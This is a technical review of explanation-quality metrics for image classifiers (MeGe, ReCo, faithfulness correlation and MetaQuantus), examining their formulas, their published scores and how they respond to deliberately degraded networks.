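The printed rates vary with the classifier's accuracy because they depend on the share of pairs that disagree. Fel writes that they make it possible to assess explanations independently of accuracy, which would fairly describe the usual rates but not these. The dependence matters less when several explanation methods are compared on the same five classifiers, because the share is the same for every method. It matters more in a degradation test, where damage changes how often the classifiers disagree.

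The formulas printed in the 2020 paper and the 2024 thesis have the same denominators and differ only in how they treat a distance equal to the threshold. But some of the reported scores are hard to obtain from the printed formula. If the smallest distance belongs to an agreeing pair, setting the threshold at that distance gives a TPR of 1 and a TNR about equal to the share of pairs that disagree, so ReCo can't be much lower than that share.

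On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, Fel and Vigouroux report a ReCo of 0.018 for Integrated Gradients and 0.004 for gradient × input. Their classifiers almost certainly disagreed on more than 2% of pairs. Under the printed formula, scores this low would then require the two most similar maps to come from a disagreeing pair for both methods. That could happen by chance, but it seems more likely that the software used the usual rates or tried only a few thresholds.

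### Choosing a distance between maps

Both measures need a number for how different two maps are. Fel and Vigouroux tried six candidates:

- Spearman's rank correlation
- SSIM, the patch-by-patch comparison used in the randomisation tests
- the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels
- the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences
- the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to rearrange one map into the other
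- the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which measures how far the highlighted areas overlap

One test moved a highlighted spot across a 32 × 32 image in 100 steps, from the left corner towards the right. The distance from the starting image should keep growing as the spot moves away. The other test added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to an image, 50 times at each strength, and checked that the distance from the clean image grew with the noise.

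All six candidates passed both tests, but SSIM and the ℓ2 norm varied more under noise, the Dice coefficient was unstable when the highlighted areas were small, and the Wasserstein distance took a lot of compute. Fel and Vigouroux chose rank correlation, in line with earlier work.

The thesis gives the distance as one minus the absolute value of the rank correlation:

$$d=1-|\rho|$$

Because the distance uses the absolute value of the rank correlation, it treats two maps with exactly opposite rankings as identical. For example, a map that scores four patches 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a map that scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a rank correlation of −1, so the distance between them is zero. In the earlier cat example for µF, these two maps scored 0.96 and −0.96. The moving-spot and added-noise tests can't reveal this problem because neither reverses the order of a map. Complete reversals are probably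 rare between well-trained classifiers, but a distance that can't detect them is a strange choice for ReCo, which is supposed to register opposite decisions.

### Scores too low for the stated distance

The distance $1-|\rho|$ is never more than 1, so the average distance can't be either, and MeGe can't fall below 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Half of the MeGe scores that Fel and Vigouroux report for undamaged classifiers are lower than this:

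| Method | Fashion-MNIST | EuroSAT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.304 | 0.410 | 0.449 | 0.495 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.362 | 0.415 | 0.457 | 0.499 |
| Gradient × input | 0.906 | 0.412 | 0.552 | 0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.904 | 0.404 | 0.584 | 0.595 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.765 | 0.667 | 0.723 | 0.777 |

By the MeGe formula, SmoothGrad's 0.362 on Fashion-MNIST implies an average distance of 1.76, and the gradient's 0.304 implies 2.29. A forgotten absolute value would not explain the gradient's score, because the distance $1-\rho$ is at most 2, so MeGe could not fall below 0.33.

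The random control is further evidence of this. Unrelated maps have a rank correlation near zero, so a control that returned random maps should have a MeGe of about 0.5 under the stated distance. But Fel reports that all the tested methods scored better than the control, including on CIFAR-10, where the gradient and SmoothGrad scored below 0.46. The tables must therefore use a different or rescaled distance, or a different formula for MeGe.

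The later sources don't resolve the discrepancy, so it is still unclear which distance produced the published scores. The thesis repeats the formula and the distance, and its own ImageNet results include a MeGe of 0.34 for Grad-CAM. Fel writes that the code for both measures is in the authors' software toolbox, Xplique. The toolbox's documentation, *API*, lists MeGe as available, with documentation to follow, but does not define it or name a distance.

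Rescaling the distances can change MeGe but not ReCo, which depends only on their order. Halving every distance in the worked example raises MeGe from 0.77 to 0.87 and leaves ReCo at 0.80. If the software used one of the norms instead of rank correlation, ReCo could change too, because norms depend on the size of the attributions and rank correlation does not. MeGe scores within one table are still comparable if the distance was the same throughout, but comparing them with scores from other software would require checking the code first.

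### The advantage of multiplying by the input

In the Fashion-MNIST column, gradient × input surprisingly has the highest MeGe of the five methods and the plain gradient has the lowest, even though the two differ only in multiplication by the pixel values. Fel and Vigouroux explain that this multiplication removes the attribution from part of the image. As with the MNIST digits, the black background becomes zero in every map, so any two maps agree there.

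The effect can be large, as in an invented image with three black background pixels and three shoe pixels. One classifier's map is (0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 2) and another's is (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3). On the shoe alone, the rank correlation is −0.5, so the classifiers largely disagree about which parts mattered. Over all six pixels, both maps rank every shoe pixel above every background pixel. This raises the correlation to 0.81, so the distance is only 0.19.

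The satellite images in EuroSAT support this explanation. They show land across the whole frame, with no black background, and the four gradient-based methods all score between 0.40 and 0.42 on them. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input have a higher MeGe, which Fel calls artificial because the input dominates the product.

ReCo corrects for this bias only some of the time. On CIFAR-100, Integrated Gradients scores higher than SmoothGrad on MeGe (0.595 vs. 0.499) but much lower on ReCo (0.018 vs. 0.132). Its maps stay similar across classifiers, but that similarity depends little on whether the classifiers agree. But on Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both have a ReCo of 0.369, well above SmoothGrad's 0.125, so ReCo does not reveal the bias there.

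### Comparing methods and comparing classifiers

High MeGe and ReCo scores are weak evidence about a classifier if the maps are unfaithful to it. Fel therefore first requires a good µF, then uses MeGe and ReCo to choose among the methods that pass. With classifiers trained on 50 ImageNet classes, Grad-CAM and RISE both had a good µF, but RISE had a ReCo of 0.59 and Grad-CAM 0.35. This is partly why Fel prefers RISE in that setting.

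The scores also depend on the type of classifier. Fel compared the ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than their input does. Both types had an accuracy of about 78%, but MeGe and ReCo were higher for the 1-Lipschitz networks with every explanation method except Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad gave the most consistent explanations of the 1-Lipschitz networks, although its ReCo on the ResNet-18 classifiers was only 0.15.

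Fel takes this as evidence that 1-Lipschitz networks are easier to explain. But the improvement could come partly from their simpler architecture, since they have only three convolutional layers, while a ResNet-18 is much deeper and has skip connections. Degrading a single architecture by increasing amounts avoids this problem, and both scores fell in that test.

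## How MeGe, ReCo and faithfulness scores respond to graded damage

Fel and Vigouroux damaged classifiers in two ways, each at three strengths, to test whether MeGe and ReCo depend on what a classifier has learned. They expected both scores to fall, because a network that has learned less should give explanations that depend more on individual images, and classifiers that disagree should more often give the same explanation. They also computed the faithfulness correlation µF for damaged networks and expected it to stay the same.

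### Noisy weights and wrong labels

The first kind of damage adds random noise to the weights of a trained network. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread of 0.5, and it goes into every convolutional layer. The strength of the damage is the share of weights that receive noise: 5, 10 or 30%. (The main text of the paper gives these as percentages of the layers, but the appendix describes a share of the parameters in each layer.)

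For the second kind, Fel and Vigouroux trained new networks with wrong labels on 5, 10 or 30% of the training images. Every condition has five networks trained on overlapping parts of the data, as MeGe and ReCo require.

In the 2022 version of the paper, the networks are ResNet-50s for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10, EuroSAT and Fashion-MNIST. The seven explanation methods are the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE. A control method returns random maps.

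Fel and Vigouroux count 175 networks in total, but the setup described here gives 140. Each dataset has one undamaged and six damaged conditions with five networks each, which makes 35 networks per dataset, and there are four datasets. Five datasets would give 175. The 2020 version used CIFAR-100 where the later one uses ImageNet, so the count probably includes both.

The undamaged networks correctly classified about 92% of images from Fashion-MNIST, 95% from EuroSAT, 78% from CIFAR-10 and 88% from the ImageNet classes. Fel and Vigouroux do not report the accuracy of any damaged network. This is a serious gap because the percentages alone are a poor measure of how badly the networks were damaged.

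The weight noise is stronger than "5%" suggests. In networks of this size, the weights of most convolutional layers usually start with a standard deviation below 0.1, and training rarely makes them much larger, so their variance stays below 0.01. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, adding it to 5% of the weights contributes an average variance of 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0125 per weight. The noise would therefore affect a typical unit more than the learned weights do. Accuracy would probably collapse, yet some of the scores below hardly change at 5%. Reporting the accuracies would have shown whether the networks were surprisingly robust or the noise was weaker than described.

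### The scores before any damage

| Method | µF, CIFAR-10 | MeGe, CIFAR-10 | ReCo, CIFAR-10 | ReCo, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
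| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE score high on both µF and ReCo, while the four gradient-based methods score low on both. MeGe does not separate these two groups, since Integrated Gradients scores slightly higher than RISE.

Part of the ReCo gap may arise because Fel and Vigouroux compute each map for the class that the network predicts. When two networks disagree, their maps explain different class scores. A method whose maps differ a lot from class to class will therefore tend to get a high ReCo, even if both networks use the image in much the same way. Comparing the two networks' maps for the same class would separate this effect from a real difference between the networks.

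### How far MeGe and ReCo fall

The 2022 version shows the effect of damage only in graphs. The 2020 version has tables for the four datasets with small images, though without Grad-CAM++, RISE or the random control. The undamaged scores in the two versions are almost identical, so they probably come from the same networks. On CIFAR-10 the tables give:

| Damage | MeGe, Integrated Gradients | MeGe, SmoothGrad | MeGe, Grad-CAM | ReCo, Integrated Gradients | ReCo, SmoothGrad | ReCo, Grad-CAM |
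|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.584 | 0.457 | 0.723 | 0.107 | 0.154 | 0.637 |
| 5% noise | 0.575 | 0.455 | 0.686 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.568 |
| 10% noise | 0.571 | 0.449 | 0.667 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.548 |
| 30% noise | 0.544 | 0.410 | 0.588 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.422 |
| 5% wrong labels | 0.571 | 0.424 | 0.642 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 0.538 |
| 10% wrong labels | 0.556 | 0.413 | 0.627 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.531 |
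| 30% wrong labels | 0.542 | 0.393 | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.369 |

Fel and Vigouroux conclude that both scores drop further the more they degrade the network, for every method, and that both metrics therefore pass. The tables mostly support this, but less uniformly for ReCo. They contain 42 series, each for one explanation method, one dataset and one kind of damage. (Five methods appear on all four datasets, and Shapley values, which average a pixel's contribution over many combinations of other pixels, appear on CIFAR-10 only.)

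MeGe is lower at 30% damage than at zero in all 42 series, and in 36 of them it falls at every step. The six exceptions are all on Fashion-MNIST. ReCo is lower at 30% than at zero in 41 series, but it rises at some step in 13 of the 42. On EuroSAT, for example, SmoothGrad's ReCo rises from 0.182 to 0.213 when 5% of the weights receive noise. Six of the 13 are on CIFAR-100, including the one series that ends higher than it began. Some of these rises are tiny and could be due to chance, since each condition has only five networks and the tables give no margins of error.

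Grad-CAM is the only method whose scores never rise with damage on any dataset. Its results also show how little the same percentage means from one dataset to another:

| Dataset | MeGe, undamaged | MeGe, 30% noise | MeGe, 30% wrong labels | ReCo, undamaged | ReCo, 30% noise | ReCo, 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.765 | 0.320 | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| EuroSAT | 0.667 | 0.357 | 0.300 | 0.591 | 0.207 | 0.141 |
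| CIFAR-10 | 0.723 | 0.588 | 0.531 | 0.637 | 0.422 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.777 | 0.039 | 0.580 | 0.800 | 0.330 | 0.744 |

With 30% wrong labels, Grad-CAM's ReCo falls almost to zero on Fashion-MNIST but by only 7% on CIFAR-100. The drop also isn't proportional to the share of wrong labels. On EuroSAT, ReCo falls from 0.591 to 0.238 with 5% wrong labels, and by only another 0.1 when the share rises to 30%.

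The MeGe of 0.039 on CIFAR-100 looks like an error. By the MeGe formula, it implies an average distance of about 25 between maps, but a distance based on rank correlation cannot exceed 2. The score may be a misprint for 0.39, which would fit the scores of 0.688 and 0.472 at lower noise. However, 0.39 would still imply a distance of 1.56, above the maximum of 1 for the distance that Fel and Vigouroux say they used.

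### Methods that barely respond

Fel and Vigouroux observe that Grad-CAM and RISE are more sensitive to damage than the other methods, and that more sensitive methods seem to have a better µF. The CIFAR-10 tables fit this well. With 30% wrong labels, MeGe falls by about 0.04 for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, by 0.06 to 0.07 for SmoothGrad and the gradient, and by 0.19 for Grad-CAM. Ranking the five methods by µF gives nearly the same order as ranking them by this drop.

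Multiplication by the input explains at least some of the weak responses. On Fashion-MNIST, where the black background keeps the maps similar, MeGe for Integrated Gradients falls only from 0.904 to 0.890 when 30% of the labels are wrong. For Grad-CAM, it falls from 0.765 to 0.258 on the same networks. The damaged networks score higher with Integrated Gradients than the undamaged ones do with Grad-CAM, so MeGe scores from different explanation methods should not be used to compare classifiers.

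On the same dataset, some scores recover as the labels get worse. SmoothGrad's ReCo drops from 0.125 to 0.031 with 5% wrong labels, then climbs to 0.056 at 10% and 0.080 at 30%. Its MeGe also rises, from 0.294 at 10% to 0.347 at 30%. This may be because the agreeing set shrinks to the easier images as the networks get worse, and the maps of those images may well be more alike. If so, MeGe understates heavy damage. MeGe could be used to detect that something was wrong with these networks, but not to distinguish 5% wrong labels from 30%.

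### Whether the scores simply follow accuracy

Fel and Vigouroux call their test necessary but not sufficient, and a metric could pass it just by tracking accuracy. Without the accuracies of the damaged networks, the best evidence on this is indirect. All the explanation methods are applied to the same five networks in each condition, so if the scores depended on accuracy alone, they should fall in similar proportions for every method. But with 30% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, MeGe falls by 27% for Grad-CAM and 7% for Integrated Gradients.

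Accuracy could still explain part of every fall in the scores. A stronger design would compare networks that are equally accurate but were degraded in different ways, for instance one with noisy weights and one trained on wrong labels. If their MeGe and ReCo scores still differed, the difference would have to come from something other than accuracy.

Weight noise gives another reason why MeGe might fall too easily. If each of the five networks gets its own random noise, their weights change in unrelated ways. Any explanation method that responds to the weights will then produce maps that differ more between networks, and MeGe will fall whether or not the networks have lost the general rules they learned. This is close to what Adebayo and colleagues had already found by randomising weights, that most maps change when the weights do.

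Wrong labels are a better test in this respect. If the labels are shuffled once, before the data are split, any two networks share three-quarters of their training images, including the wrong labels. The two networks could in principle learn the same bad rules and produce similar maps, so a fall in MeGe is more informative.

The 2020 tables also include a third kind of damage, missing from the later version. It is labelled "limited" and has levels of 75, 50 and 25%, apparently the share of the training images that the networks were trained on. Networks trained on less data should rely more on individual images, which is what MeGe is meant to detect. Grad-CAM's scores behave as expected, with MeGe on CIFAR-10 falling from 0.723 to 0.698, 0.697 and 0.641. The result is much weaker for the gradient-based methods. On EuroSAT, the MeGe of Integrated Gradients rises from 0.404 to 0.438 at the 50%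 level and is still 0.419 at 25%. On CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad's MeGe is higher at every reduced level than with all the data. These failures are more troubling than an odd reading at one noise level, because this kind of damage is the closest of the three to algorithmic stability, the idea MeGe comes from.

### The flat µF curves

For µF, Fel and Vigouroux set random subsets containing 15% of the image to zero and averaged the scores over 10,000 test images. On the ImageNet networks, µF stays roughly level for all the methods, under both kinds of damage and at all strengths. The scores of the damaged networks appear only in a graph, so small changes are hard to rule out, but the graph shows no fall comparable to the one in Grad-CAM's MeGe or ReCo.

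µF varies widely between methods and datasets, so the flat curves do not mean that it is unresponsive in general. On the undamaged ImageNet networks, it is 0.47 for the gradient, 0.48 for SmoothGrad and 0.67 for RISE, and Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, gives 0.69 for Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the gradient (0.23) and Grad-CAM (0.91) is three times as wide.

Fel and Vigouroux set out to show that µF would fail their test. In their view, µF measures whether a map reflects the network's strategy, regardless of how good that strategy is, so a faithful map of a bad network should score as well as one of a good network.

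This is why they use µF as a precondition for reading the other two scores. On CIFAR-10, MeGe alone would favour Integrated Gradients over RISE, by 0.58 to 0.56. But µF is 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.84 for RISE, so the MeGe score for Integrated Gradients is much less trustworthy. Among the three methods with a high µF, Grad-CAM has the best ReCo and Grad-CAM++ has the best MeGe. On ImageNet, RISE beats Grad-CAM on both scores, with a MeGe of 0.66 against 0.34.

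Fel and Vigouroux describe µF as a "confidence bound" on MeGe and ReCo. This is a rule of thumb, since they derive no inequality that limits one score by another and give no minimum acceptable µF. In practice, 0.67 was good enough on ImageNet and 0.48 was not.

The rule also inherits the weaknesses of µF. Fel notes that a faithfulness measure may favour explanation methods that use the same baseline value as the measure. RISE may benefit from this, because it hides parts of the image by setting them to zero and µF removes pixels in the same way. A shared baseline is not enough for a good score, though, since Integrated Gradients also starts from an image of zeros and has one of the lowest µF scores on CIFAR-10.

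### Networks that should score better

Besides damaging networks, Fel and Vigouroux tested the 1-Lipschitz networks, which they expected to have better explanations. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which, for any two inputs $x$ and $z$,

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le L\,|x-z|$$

A 1-Lipschitz network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which limits how large the gradient can be. Fel and Vigouroux enforced this by constraining the weights of each layer so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

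On CIFAR-10, the two types of network had these ReCo scores:

| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Accuracy is roughly equal here, so it can't explain why SmoothGrad's ReCo is six times as high. ReCo clearly responds to some other property of the networks, and the degradation test could not have shown this.

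The Lipschitz constant itself is unlikely to be that property. If a network's output can change by up to 20 times as much as its input, dividing all its class scores by 20 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction or the order of the pixels in any gradient map. MeGe and ReCo would therefore stay the same if they used a distance based on rank correlation. The gain must come from the constraint's effect on training, or from the simpler architecture of the 1-Lipschitz networks.

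The abstract by Fel and colleagues states that 1-Lipschitz networks give general and consistent explanations "regardless of the explanation method used". Grad-CAM++ is an exception, since its ReCo halved and it was the only method whose MeGe did not improve. The closely related Grad-CAM gained almost nothing. Fel and Vigouroux report the Grad-CAM++ exception without explaining it.

The best method by ReCo is therefore Grad-CAM for the ResNet-18s and SmoothGrad for the 1-Lipschitz networks. Fel and Vigouroux accept that the best method depends on the network and the dataset, but still name Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE as the three that give faithful, general and consistent explanations in their experiments. For Grad-CAM++, that recommendation holds only for the ResNets.

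### Little use since 2022

MeGe and ReCo do not seem to have caught on. Fel's 2024 thesis restates the degradation experiment with the same number of networks (175) and the same conclusions. By late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a detailed criticism of either measure, so the evidence for both still comes mainly from their creators' own experiments.

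One likely reason is the amount of computation. Both measures require at least two trained networks, and Fel and Vigouroux used five, computing a map of every image from each. For RISE on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 images and 1,000 masks per image, a single condition takes 300 million passes through a network. µF needs only one network. Most people who want to compare explanation methods also have only one finished classifier, and they may not have access to its training data.

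Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, study how sensitive explanations are to randomness in training and find no single measure that handles the whole problem. They recommend a correlation metric for comparing many designs, and also value it because cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of it and its confidence intervals are simple to compute. They recommend box plots, which show the spread of the results as well as the average, for examining an individual model.

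Confidence intervals would help with MeGe and ReCo too, by showing whether a change such as the rise in ReCo from 0.075 to 0.086 between 5 and 10% noise, for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, could be due to chance. Retraining on identical data with only the random starting weights changed would show how much of the distance between two maps comes from chance rather than from the missing images.

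## MetaQuantus: scoring metrics by their response to small and large damage

A metric can detect damage to a classifier only if its scores are fairly steady to begin with. Tomsett and colleagues checked this for faithfulness metrics on a single undamaged network, using reliability tests from psychology, and found the metrics unreliable. In 2023 Hedström and colleagues introduced MetaQuantus, a framework and software package for testing many kinds of explanation metrics. It disturbs a trained network or the input image twice, once too slightly to change the prediction and once strongly enough to change it. It then scores the metric on how well it ignores the slight disturbance and responds to the strong one.

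### Reliability tests from psychology

Psychologists check whether different raters agree about the same person, and whether different tests of one trait give similar results. Tomsett and colleagues adapt these checks by treating the network as the person, each explanation method as a test, each image as a rater and the metric as the scoring rule.

Their CIFAR-10 network was 86% accurate. They explained all 10,000 test images with the gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (closely related to LRP) and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. They added an edge detector as a baseline.

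They compared three metrics. The first is the area over the pixel-flipping curve, where higher is better. The second is the same area with the least important pixels removed first, where lower is better. The third replaces one pixel at a time and correlates its attribution with the drop in score, much like µF with single-pixel subsets.

To measure agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

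$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the images disagree about the ranking of the explanation methods, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If every image gives the same ranking, α is 1, and if the rankings are random, it is 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, and with 100 pixels removed for the two areas, the results were:

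| Metric | α, pixels replaced by the average colour | α, pixels replaced by random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because the metrics ranked it more consistently than the real methods.

A valid metric can have a low α. One explanation method may be more faithful on one image and another method on the next, and a valid metric would then rank them differently. Tomsett and colleagues accept that the causes of a low α are hard to separate.

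Their other results are harder to defend. When pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient × input ranked first if the most important pixels were replaced first, and last if the least important were. In the second case, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. A metric that ranks an edge detector above methods that use the network is a poor measure of faithfulness.

For SHAP, the two areas had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Since high is good for one area and low is good for the other, the images on which SHAP scored best by one measure tended to be those on which it scored worst by the other. Both areas are probably large whenever the class score falls easily, no matter which pixels are removed.

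Psychologists also give the same person the same test twice. Tomsett and colleagues left this check out because a fixed network and a deterministic explanation method always produce the same map. MetaQuantus does something roughly equivalent by scoring the explanation again after a disturbance that should make no difference.

### Weak and strong noise

The weight test multiplies every weight in the network by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. Weak noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, so a weight of 0.2 usually ends up between 0.1996 and 0.2004. Strong noise has a standard deviation of 2.0, which reverses the sign of about 31% of the weights and makes many others several times larger. The noise here is proportional to the weight, whereas Fel and Vigouroux added noise of the same size to large and small weights.

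The input test adds a random number to every pixel, between −0.001 and 0.001 for weak noise and between 0 and 1 for strong noise. It leaves the classifier unchanged, so only the weight test degrades the model.

After each disturbance, the software computes new maps and scores them with the metric. The maps explain the class the network originally predicted, even if the damaged network now predicts another. In the main experiments, Hedström and colleagues drew the noise five times and ran the whole procedure three times.

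### Four scores and their average

MetaQuantus compares a metric's scores before and after the noise in two ways. The first is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores have shifted in one direction. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a shift at least this large by chance, so a high p-value means that the test found little evidence of a change. The framework averages the p-values over $K$ draws of noise:

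$$\mathrm{IAC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k$$

After strong noise the score should change, so MetaQuantus uses 1 − IAC instead.

The second comparison goes through every combination of $N$ images and $L$ explanation methods:

$$\mathrm{IEC}=\frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L}U_{ij}$$

After weak noise, $U_{ij}$ is 1 if method $j$ has kept its rank on image $i$, and 0 otherwise. After strong noise, it is 1 if the method's score on that image has become worse. The result is four components, each between 0 and 1:

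| Component | Noise | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Score stability | Weak | Average p-value |
| Score reaction | Strong | 1 minus the average p-value |
| Rank stability | Weak | Share of ranks that stay the same |
| Share worsened | Strong | Share of scores that become worse |

Their plain average is the meta-consistency score, which would be 1 for a perfect metric.

Take an invented metric for which high is good, with three explanation methods and two images:

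| Image | Method | Before | After weak noise | After strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grad-CAM | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Gradient | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Gradient | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Weak noise leaves the ranking on image 1 unchanged, but on image 2 Integrated Gradients and the gradient swap places. Four of the six ranks stay the same, so rank stability is 0.67. Strong noise worsens every score except that of Integrated Gradients on image 1, so the share of scores that worsened is 5/6, or 0.83. If the average p-values over a larger set of images were 0.40 for weak noise and 0.05 for strong noise, the meta-consistency would be (0.40 + 0.95 + 0.67 + 0.83) / 4, or about 0.71.

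### Results for ten metrics

Hedström and colleagues tested two metrics from each of five families. Entropy, µF, pixel-flipping, the pointing game, max-sensitivity and the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) have all appeared above. The other four are:

- sparseness, which measures how unequally a map distributes its attribution, using the Gini index
- relevance mass accuracy, the share of the attribution that lies inside the outline of the object
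- random logit, which compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another class and rewards a difference
- the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image

The published tables give two rows for each metric and distinguish the tests only by shading. The first row is the weight test and the second is the input test. Hedström and colleagues write that localisation metrics barely react to strong noise in the input test, and the second rows show this pattern.

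On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and 206 images, no metric reached 1. The robustness and randomisation families did best and the complexity family worst. The MNIST results, from 1,024 images and six explanation methods, show a broadly similar pattern:

| Family | Metric | Meta-consistency, weight test | Meta-consistency, input test | Share worsened, weight test | Share worsened, input test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
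| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Complexity | Entropy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness | µF | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | Pixel-flipping | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Localisation | Pointing game | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Localisation | Relevance mass accuracy | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Randomisation | Random logit | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
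| Randomisation | MPRT | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Robustness | Max-sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Hedström and colleagues attribute the weak reaction of the localisation metrics to the size of the box around the object. The box covers about 35% of an MNIST image, and a large box makes it easy to score well whatever the map shows. As support, they point to a dataset of digits pasted onto small photographs, where the box covers only 25% of the image and the localisation metrics react more.

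But this fits the pointing game only under the weight test. Under strong input noise, the share that worsened is still 0.001 on the pasted digits. If the noise had moved the highest-scoring pixel to a random position, that pixel would have fallen outside the smaller box three times out of four. Either the highest-scoring pixel stayed on the digit despite the noise, or something else in the test kept the score from changing.

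The gap between the two robustness metrics under input noise may come from their different divisors. Both measure how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, but max-sensitivity divides this by the size of the image's pixel values, and the local Lipschitz estimate divides it by the size of the change in the image. Strong noise brightens a mostly black digit image, which increases max-sensitivity's divisor and lowers its score, and a lower score counts as better. Weight noise does not change the image, and under it the shares for the two metrics are within 0.03 of each other on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the pasted digits.

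### Pixel-flipping against µF

Pixel-flipping reacts to strong noise more than µF does, but mostly in the input test:

| Dataset | Share worsened, weight test: pixel-flipping | Share worsened, weight test: µF | Share worsened, input test: pixel-flipping | Share worsened, input test: µF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| MNIST | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
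| Pasted digits | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

When the noise damages the classifier, the advantage is small, and on the pasted digits µF reacts more. The 0.86 is therefore little help in choosing a metric to detect a degraded model.

That number is also hard to interpret. Hedström and colleagues use the area under the pixel-flipping curve, where a larger area is worse. But strong noise normally lowers the network's score for the class it originally predicted, which by itself shrinks the area, as in the cat example. It would therefore be surprising if the area grew in 86% of cases. If the software counted smaller areas as worse, the drop in the class score could explain most of the result, without any change in the quality of the maps. Checking which direction the software treats as worse would settle the question.

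For µF, the shares are all fairly close to one half, so strong damage raises the score nearly as often as it lowers it. This is consistent with the flat µF curves that Fel and Vigouroux found.

µF also ranks explanation methods inconsistently. After weak noise on MNIST, its rank stability is 0.19, against 0.30 for pixel-flipping and at least 0.65 for the eight other metrics. Hedström and colleagues suggest that faithfulness metrics are sensitive to their settings. Another likely cause is that both faithfulness metrics replaced pixels with random values, and µF also samples random subsets. Their rankings for a single image might differ between two runs even with no noise at all. A control with zero noise would show how much of the instability comes from the metric's own sampling.

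A tutorial by Hedström (2024) shows how much the settings can matter. She computed µF for three explanation methods on 100 skin-lesion images, using 24 combinations of baseline value, subset size and correlation type. Each method ranked first in seven to nine combinations, close to the eight expected if the order were random. Some of this variation is sampling error, because only ten subsets were used per image.

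MetaQuantus is not much help in choosing between such settings. When Hedström and colleagues tried 12 versions of µF on ImageNet, replacing subsets of 102 pixels with the average colour did best, but the components of the score differed little between versions. Equally reliable settings can still favour different explanation methods.

### Two deliberately bad metrics

Hedström and colleagues checked the framework with two metrics that ignore the network, the image and the map. One returns the same set of scores every time. The other draws new random scores. With four explanation methods, the results were:

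| Component | Constant metric | Random metric, weight test | Random metric, input test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score stability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Score reaction | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Rank stability | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share worsened | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

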